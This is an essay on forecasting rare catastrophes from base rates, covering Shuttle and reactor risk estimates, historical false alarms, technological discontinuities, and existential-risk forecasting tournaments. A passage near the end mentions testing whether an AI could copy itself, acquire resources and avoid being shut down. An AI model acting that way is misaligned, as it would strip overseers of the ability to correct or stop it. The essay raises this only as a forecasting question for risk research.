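The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Before the accident, NASA managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, Richard Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

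NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in a million, compared with 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100.

The managers had a base rate. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type of booster the Shuttle used, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people. NASA wrote in 1985 that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." GAO's *Space Shuttle* reports that after the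 accident, the National Research Council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative assessments and recommended that it make more use of numbers.

Each Shuttle flew with two solid rockets, so 135 flights used 270 of them. Ullian's raw count implies about 11 failures, but only one occurred, on Challenger. Feynman had already suggested a lower rate of 1 in 50 for designs past their early faults, and thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the expected number of failures is 2.7 and the chance of one or none is about a quarter, so the adjusted base rate was consistent with the record. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

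The base rate of rocket failures came close to the total number of shuttle losses partly by luck, because it overstated the danger of rocket failure and left out the foam that destroyed Columbia.

Forecasters who excluded uncrewed rockets could still use earlier crewed flights as a reference class. Before the Shuttle, the United States had flown 31 crewed missions and lost none in flight. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 33 chance of loss on the next flight, and Jeffreys' prior gives 1 in 64. The estimate depends on the prior, but under any reasonable prior, 31 flights are too few to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster couldn't support it either, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, a run of 24 successes had a 79% chance of happening.

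The managers did rely on past flights in one respect. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a third of their radius. Because a seal failed in tests only when the cut was three times as deep, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor of three for a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so each eroded seal was a sign of trouble. Officials disregarded this evidence and took each safe landing as a reason to accept the same damage again, which comes close to normalcy bias.

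Feynman used past faults to estimate the risk of failure in the Space Shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would include at least one surprise. Since a mission takes about 500 seconds, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA managers had claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines. Feynman's method uses a base rate of faults and allows for improvement, and forecasters can apply it before a disaster happens.

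The risk also changed over time. collectSPACE reports that NASA later judged the Shuttle ten times safer near the end of the programme than on its first flight in 1981. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that the agency had by then assured the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. The engineers and Ullian couldn't know the risk precisely, but they had good evidence that it was far higher than an airliner's. The programme's manager, John Shannon, was therefore too generous when he said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was.

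### Reactor meltdowns

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear power station from the chances that its parts would fail. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen listed ways an accident could start and multiplied the chance of each by the chance that the safety systems would then fail. In an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the core melts from this cause once in 100,000 years. The team added up the causes and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

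The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 19,000 reactor-years since then, so at that rate we would expect about one core melt. Cores melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the chance of three or more accidents was about 7%. Five cores melted in total, which would be much less likely if the meltdowns were independent, but the three at Fukushima shared a cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup generators. Multiplying separate failure rates understates the chance of such events unless analysts also account for shared causes.

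The case against WASH-1400 is weaker still if we count only the kind of plant it studied, which excludes Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from American reactors. The United States has had one core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, and the predicted rate implied roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one in that time. The estimate was probably too low, but by far less than the Shuttle managers' estimate. Reviewers had complained mainly that the study's margins of error were far too narrow, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before Three Mile Island.

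A base rate would have done worse than the engineering model. By 1975 American commercial reactors of this type had run for roughly 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Laplace's rule gives a rate of one melt per 302 reactor-years, which implies about 63 core melts since then. If we count accidents, the engineering model was too low by a factor of three and the base rate too high by a factor of 21. If we count melted cores, the factors are five and 13. Adding experimental reactors wouldn't have helped much, because several had already melted some of their fuel.

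Counting past failures worked better for the Shuttle than for reactors because thousands of earlier rockets had flown and more than a hundred had failed. For reactors, the count was zero over a short period, so the estimate depended mostly on the prior, as it does for man-made extinction.

### Alarms that came to nothing

In December 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He argued that if enough countries had enough bombs, accident or madness was statistically certain to set one off eventually. He was right that small risks add up, but he had no figure for the risk per bomb. If each of the roughly 20,000 nuclear weapons in 1960 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year, we would expect two explosions a year. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the probability of any explosion in a decade would be about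 2%.

The record available to Snow already counted against near-certainty. For an explosion to be 95% likely within ten years, its annual probability would have to be about 26%, and at that rate there was only a 1% chance of the 15 years since Nagasaki passing without one. Sevilla and Erdil's formula would have given 10/25, or 40%. Snow could fairly have replied that there were far more bombs in 1960 than in 1946, but even a pessimistic base rate would have improved his forecast.

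*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that population would outrun the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million people, mainly in Asia and Africa. Farmers adopted new high-yield crops, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Even someone who didn't foresee the larger harvests could have doubted the forecast, because no famine in history had killed hundreds of millions. The worst on record, in China less than ten years before the book, had killed tens of millions at most.

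The other two alarms are harder to count as errors. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that would combine genes from different organisms, because the results might spread disease or cancer. They didn't say that this would happen or how likely it was. A request to wait until somebody has checked can be reasonable even when the danger turns out to be small, just as a resident can sensibly leave town on a 17% chance of flooding.

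Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny machines that copy themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 60 billion in ten hours, and if nothing limited their food or energy, they would soon consume everything alive. People called this "grey goo". Drexler later argued that such an accident was unlikely because useful nanotechnology wouldn't require machines that could survive on their own. No one has built such a machine, which is evidence about how hard it is to make, not about what it would do. The forecast gave no date, so a sceptic can't count it as a false alarm.

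### Whether precautions explain the quiet

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Suppose a real danger would cause a disaster 90% of the time if people ignored it and 9% of the time if they took precautions, and an imaginary danger never would. Without precautions, people are ten times as likely to avoid disaster if the danger is imaginary as if it is real, but with precautions they are only 1.1 times as likely. The absence of a disaster after people take precautions is therefore hardly evidence that the danger was imaginary.

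After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, the US government required special laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA. It relaxed the rules from the end of the 1970s as experience accumulated, and laboratories across the world went on to do a vast number of experiments with recombinant DNA without a known outbreak. Strict containment can't explain the lack of known outbreaks after the rules were relaxed, so this record is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from someone who sets out to build a dangerous pathogen.

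Precautions may have mattered more for Snow's forecast. During the 1960s the United States fitted electronic locks to many of its nuclear weapons and stopped keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. It ended these flights after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. In both crashes the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion, because the designers had tried to prevent an accident from causing one. We can't tell how likely a nuclear explosion would have been without these measures, but it is hard to believe that one was nearly certain within the decade and that the measures prevented it.

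Ehrlich's failed forecast is harder to excuse by pointing to precautions. Better seeds and fertiliser did prevent hunger, but he had written that the famines would come despite any emergency programme, so his forecast already allowed for attempts to stop them.

Molina and Rowland were right that chlorofluorocarbons endangered the ozone layer, and their warning helped prevent worse damage. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals, and ozone has begun to recover. Someone who looked only at ozone levels in the middle of this century might wrongly conclude that the warning had been exaggerated.

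### Counting technological jumps

One could count how often technology has leapt ahead of its trend, rather than counting famous errors. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has done this to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including building height, the speed of transatlantic messages and the power of explosives.

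The study measures a jump, or *discontinuity*, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. A researcher called a jump *robust* if they judged the old trend clear enough for the jump to be a real break from it.

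Of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14, spread over 12 trends, were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. The author would not be surprised if closer checking changed one or two entries on this list, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

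Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone who had forecast explosive power in 1944 by extending the past trend would have missed the atomic bomb.

These results don't show how often jumps occur in technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps and for which it could find data. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers collected about 90 suggestions from friends, readers and online searches, and offered a reward for more. They describe the sample as heavily skewed towards large jumps and the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound.

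The rate also depends on how one averages. Averaging the rates of individual trends gives about 0.1% a year for large robust jumps. If that rate held, a given trend would have a 7% chance of a jump by 2100, but the chance of at least one among 38 independent trends would be 94%. When AI Impacts instead pooled all the years of all the trends, the rate of discontinuities was only about 0.02% a year, partly because some trends begin with thousands of years of sparse data.

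Some jumps also depend on the choice of measure or curve. There is no clear sign that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially.

For someone worried about new dangers, the study's most serious gap is that it usually excludes a data point with fewer than two earlier ones, since there is no trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise sets aside measures that start from zero. Such rules would often exclude a wholly new kind of weapon. The ten events also include jumps that weren't dangerous, such as an Egyptian pyramid and a bridge. Some dangers develop without a jump, as when the gases that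 damaged the ozone layer came into use through ordinary commercial growth.

### Why famous cases can't give an error rate

To measure how often status-quo forecasters miss real dangers and how often they take false alarms seriously, we would need to count the real dangers they dismissed, the real dangers they took seriously, the unreal dangers they took seriously, and the unreal dangers they dismissed. The miss rate is the share of real dangers they dismissed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unreal dangers they took seriously. A list of only misses and false alarms leaves out the correct forecasts, so both rates calculated from it would be 100%.

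Examples of missed dangers and false alarms don't show how often warnings prove right. That requires the total number of warnings, which is almost impossible to find because people rarely record a warning that everyone ignored and that came to nothing. Suppose a century produces 1,000 warnings about new technologies, and ten prove right. A forecaster who gave each a 1% chance would have done as well as anyone could without knowing more about the individual cases. A forecaster who gave each a 0.01% chance would have expected 0.1 disasters rather than ten, and would have been badly overconfident. Both forecasters would have thought each of the ten disasters unlikely, so a history of only those disasters couldn't show which forecaster to trust.

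A single forecast is also hard to judge. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi once called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility. When his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Fermi later built a reactor that produced such a reaction. But events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so we can't tell whether his estimate was too low without knowing how often the other things he gave 10% happened.

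Hindsight affects which statements people remember, as well as which events. Around 1930 Rutherford told a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy. Writers seldom quote either remark. A warning can also be hard to score once the outcome is known. Soddy was right that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives, but in 1903 he also suggested that a suitable detonator might return the whole planet to chaos. That warning could count as a hit because atomic weapons were built, or as a false alarm because the planet was not destroyed.

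A biased list of cases can bias later work that draws on it. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that it took its cases largely from the AI Impacts study and left out important technologies that had developed without a jump. Adding more cases from the same source would not fix such a bias.

To get an error rate, a researcher would have to choose a set of forecasts before learning how they turned out, and then follow all of them. Hanson's suggestion of counting every event that someone had predicted and called unprecedented would partly do this. Safety estimates for rockets and reactors are easier to collect, because regulators require them and keep them on file. But an error rate based on them would apply to accidents of a familiar size, not to extinction.

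## How generalist forecasters used base rates, and how they scored

The XPT, the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, provides forecasts that nobody picked with hindsight. Its participants answered 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of those had known outcomes by mid-2025. They also wrote down their reasons, so we can see how they used base rates.

### The forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who were generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and 80 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They later joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote up the best case for high and low forecasts. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

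A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The overall figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the nuclear figures in its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
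|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Hadshar also reports the superforecasters' median forecasts for other hazards. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones, and the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%. Their median for extinction from natural hazards was roughly a tenth of the nuclear figure, or about 0.007%, close to the tightest bound from the survival of the genus *Homo* (0.0085%).

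The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from these separate causes add up to less than 0.5%, which is less than half their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes, but some forecasters may also have allowed for hazards that nobody asked about.

### Whether a record brings agreement

If base rates help people agree, the experts and superforecasters should have been closest on hazards with a history. In percentage points, they were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but ratios are a better comparison because even large disagreements about tiny probabilities look small in percentage points. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI and twice theirs for nuclear weapons. For extinction, the ratios were 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear weapons.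 Decades of experience with nuclear weapons may have helped people agree on the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war, but apparently not on the chance of one that kills nearly everyone.

The nuclear forecasts for 2030 follow the same pattern. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event, and experts gave 4.5%. But the experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and 20 times theirs for extinction. Nuclear weapons have killed thousands of people twice but have never killed anything like a tenth of humanity. Only four nuclear experts answered the first question and 13 answered the others, so a few different answers could have changed these ratios.

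The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. The forecasters' written arguments support this. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction, which would raise their median forecast regardless of the historical record they had to work from.

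The wording of a question can also change estimates of very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far weaker effect could account for a sevenfold or eightfold gap.

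### Counting nuclear attacks

Most forecasters who looked for a base rate of nuclear catastrophe used zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the bombings as a single event. A few excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which reduced the count to zero.

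When forecasters counted zero past cases, some used the rule of three or another statistical method, and others named no method. One team wrote that different base rates gave estimates that "differ by an order of magnitude, or even more."

The table uses some of these choices to estimate the chance that a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people within eight years, roughly the time from the tournament to the end of 2030.

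| What the forecaster counts | Method | Chance within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Two attacks in 77 years | Frequency | 19% |
| One attack in 77 years | Frequency | 10% |
| None outside a world war | Laplace's rule | 9% |
| None outside a world war | Jeffreys' prior | 5% |
| None outside a world war | Rule of three, misused as an estimate | 27% |

The superforecasters' median of 4% is lower than all of these and corresponds to about one attack every 200 years. They may have thought the world had become more careful since 1945, or they may have started from a lower prior. Their most common scenario was Russia using a nuclear weapon over its war in Ukraine, so they did take current events into account. Some argued that the war made the next two years unusually dangerous. Others called this recency bias and spread the risk evenly over time.

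The medians for a nuclear catastrophe fit the second view. Superforecasters gave 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, or about 0.04% to 0.07% a year in each period. Their median for nuclear extinction, however, rose from 0.001% by 2030 to 0.074% by 2100, which implies an annual risk about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2030. A steady base rate can't produce that rise, so they must have either expected something to change or rounded very small numbers inconsistently.

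Many forecasters adjusted the count for near misses by listing them and estimating each one's chance of ending in war. They recognised that deciding which incidents to list is hard and that governments may be keeping others secret. One team concluded that with a base rate of zero and many near misses, any adjustment would be "very subjective."

### How long humanity will last

The participants also gave a year by which they thought human extinction was as likely as not. Williams, who wrote up the tournament's wider questions with the institute, reports a median of the year 15,000 for superforecasters and 6261 for experts. These dates are later than the forecasts for 2100 imply. If the risk continued at the same annual rate after 2100, the chance of extinction would reach 50% by about the year 7400 using the superforecasters' 1% forecast, and by about 2900 using the experts' 6%.

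Both groups therefore seem to have expected the risk to fall eventually. The teams disagreed about what they called the time-of-perils hypothesis, the idea that humanity faces unusual danger now and will be much safer if it survives. Anyone who accepts it has to reject a constant hazard, because the past then understates the present danger and the present overstates the risk in the distant future. Some forecasters instead used the doomsday argument to estimate how many people will ever live.

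### Finding a base rate for AI

Forecasters had no past disasters caused by advanced AI to count, so they looked for other records. One team doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon because AI experts had often predicted breakthroughs too early. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, could see why someone who followed AI through the news would find 75 years of hype. But he thought the pattern had recently reversed and people were now underestimating progress. He struggled to persuade his colleagues to look closely enough to see why.

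A small earlier record supported McCluskey. One team cited a tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks. But both records are about how fast AI improves, and neither includes a case in which an advanced AI had the chance to kill everyone.

Another team thought extinction was very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate," because killing nearly everyone would be difficult. But most of the argument for this was about causes rather than base rates. Two million people live in the Sahara, and about 10,000 belong to peoples with no contact with the rest of the world. One team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI could invent weapons nobody had thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable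 while pursuing some other goal.

These are inside-view arguments, even though they support the low forecasts that people associate with the outside view. The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore not a pure base-rate estimate. A forecaster who accepted that survival in remote places was unlikely would have to raise the estimate, whatever the historical record.

### Two starting points for the same debate

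Few people changed their minds during the tournament. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave people more time. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

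The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. One of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

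Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. Both priors have historical support, since most years do resemble the year before and many extinctions did follow human arrival, but each leaves out the other's best evidence.

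The two groups expected similar AI capabilities by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' prior that change is slow seems to have affected their view of what powerful AI would do more than their view of whether anyone would build it.

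The project also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Moving the median sceptic from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 210. In one of their examples of a useful question, a sceptic goes from 1% to 3.4%, a ratio of about 3.5. It would take more than four independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach 210.

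Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably weak if it doesn't persuade careful people after many hours. Another replied that the organisers had chosen these people because they were sceptical. The reply is fair, but the superforecasters in the original tournament weren't chosen for scepticism, and they hardly changed their minds either.

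The sceptics did not think a low probability was a reason to ignore the danger. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The first scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

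Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2022, the median superforecaster had predicted the first AI gold medal for 2035, and the median expert for 2030.

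| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. They are more fairly read as one large surprise, to which the experts had given more probability. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

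Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' larger errors on both questions help explain why the two groups had similar scores overall.

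The scoring tested status-quo forecasting directly by comparing forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, though not the one that extended the trend.

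This result supports status-quo forecasts, but its scope is limited. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change will do well on such questions in almost any two- or three-year period, including one just before a disaster. Such a forecast would have missed the AI results, just as extending the trend in explosive power would have missed the atomic bomb.

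Forecasts over shorter periods have done better on AI. The research group Epoch AI found that median forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close to the results. This is consistent with the tournament, whose participants were forecasting almost three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

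### Capability and catastrophe

Someone who expected AI to take longer to win a gold medal than it did has not necessarily underestimated the chance that AI will kill everyone. That chance also depends on what capable systems would do and how people would respond, and none of the 38 questions tested forecasters' beliefs about either.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When they were told to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%. Assuming AGI therefore reduces the experts' median from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI exists.

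The AI results are still a reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates. But going by these answers, even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate only four- or fivefold, leaving it well below the experts' estimates.

The institute found something similar for pathogens in a 2025 study. Biosecurity experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. They would raise it to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing in 2025 suggested that one system already had. So most had misjudged the timing, and by the experts' own reasoning the risk was five times their starting figure. The test result doesn't show whether 1.5% is accurate.

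### Why scores say little about small probabilities

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk. So the tournament's organisers can't yet use short-range accuracy to tell whose long-range forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of soon being embarrassed by the results. That may be true, but people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive in 2060 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

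Even if all the forecasters are honest, 38 questions are too few to tell reliably who is better at forecasting rare events. Suppose a series of independent events each has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the first scores 0.0002 when an event doesn't happen and the second scores 0.000002, so the better forecaster does slightly worse. When an event does happen, they score 1.960 and 1.996, so the better forecaster does better by about 0.036.

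The 1% forecaster scores better only if the event happens in at least about one of every 180 questions. Over 38 questions, there is a 68% chance that no event happens and the worse forecaster gets the better score.

The same arithmetic gives the number of questions needed for a reliable comparison. If the true chance is p and the wrong forecaster says q, the right forecaster's average advantage per question is 2(p − q)². The standard deviation of that advantage from one question to the next is 4|p − q|√(p(1 − p)). For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the number of questions must be

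n = 16p(1 − p)/(p − q)²

If the true chance p is 0.01 and the rival forecast q is 0.001, the formula gives 16 × 0.0099/0.000081, or about 2,000 independent questions. Another common measure, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes overconfidence more heavily and would require about 1,100. If the true chance is 6% and the rival forecast is 1%, as in the overall extinction forecasts, the Brier score requires about 360.

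The absence of a catastrophe can reveal little about who forecast better, as one of the tournament's questions shows. Superforecasters gave a median 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and nuclear experts gave 2%. No such attack happened, which favours the superforecasters by 0.00035 on the Brier score. The mathematics olympiad question, scored as a yes-or-no question in the same way, favours the experts by 0.24, so it would take about 680 results like the nuclear one to offset it.

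Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against repeated trials, and nobody would be left to score them if it happened. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have already known one another's views. It is still unclear whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about events decades away.

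The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one.

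## Allowing for the chance that the past no longer applies

A forecaster who suspects that the world has become more dangerous can still use the base rate. They can treat "the past still applies" and "the hazard has risen" as two hypotheses, give each a starting weight, and update both on the years survived so far. The forecast is the average of the two hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their updated probabilities. Unlike the weights in an average over reference classes, these weights are probabilities that evidence can change.

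### Two hazards and 80 years of survival

Suppose the annual chance of extinction is 0.001% if the past still applies, which is close to the 1-in-87,000 bound on natural extinction, and 0.5% if the hazard rose after the Second World War. Eighty years have passed since the war without extinction, and 74 remain until 2100.

The chance of surviving 80 years is

0.99999⁸⁰ ≈ 99.9%

at the low hazard and

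0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 67.0%

at the high one. For someone who started with a weight of 50% on each hypothesis, Bayes' theorem now gives the high hazard a weight of

(0.5 × 0.670)/(0.5 × 0.670 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 40%

Over the next 74 years, the chance of extinction is 0.074% at the low hazard and 31% at the high one. The forecast for 2100 is therefore

0.40 × 31% + 0.60 × 0.074% ≈ 12.5%

Someone who started with a weight of 1% on the high hazard would now give it 0.67%, and their forecast would be 0.28%. The two people agree on both hazards, the record and the updating rule, yet one forecast is 44 times the other.

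Eighty years of survival favours the low hazard by only 1.5 to 1, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the starting weights. The person who began with a 50% weight on the high hazard would need about 920 years without extinction to lower that weight to 1%. In this model, the XPT generalists' median forecast of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 corresponds to a starting weight of about 4% on the high hazard, and the specialists' forecast of 6% corresponds to a starting weight of about 26%.

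The result also depends on how far the hazard might have risen.

| Annual chance if the hazard has risen | Chance of surviving 80 years | Weight now, starting at 50% | Forecast for 2100, starting at 50% | Forecast for 2100, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 49% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 40% | 12.5% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 45% | 31% | 16% | 0.31% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.09% |

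Survival is strong evidence against a hazard of 5% a year, but much weaker evidence against hazards of around 0.5% or 1%. People could easily have survived those for 80 years, yet they would be very dangerous over the next 74. A starting weight of 50% on the hazard having risen to 0.5% only five years ago would fall just to 49%, and the forecast for the next 74 years would be 15%.

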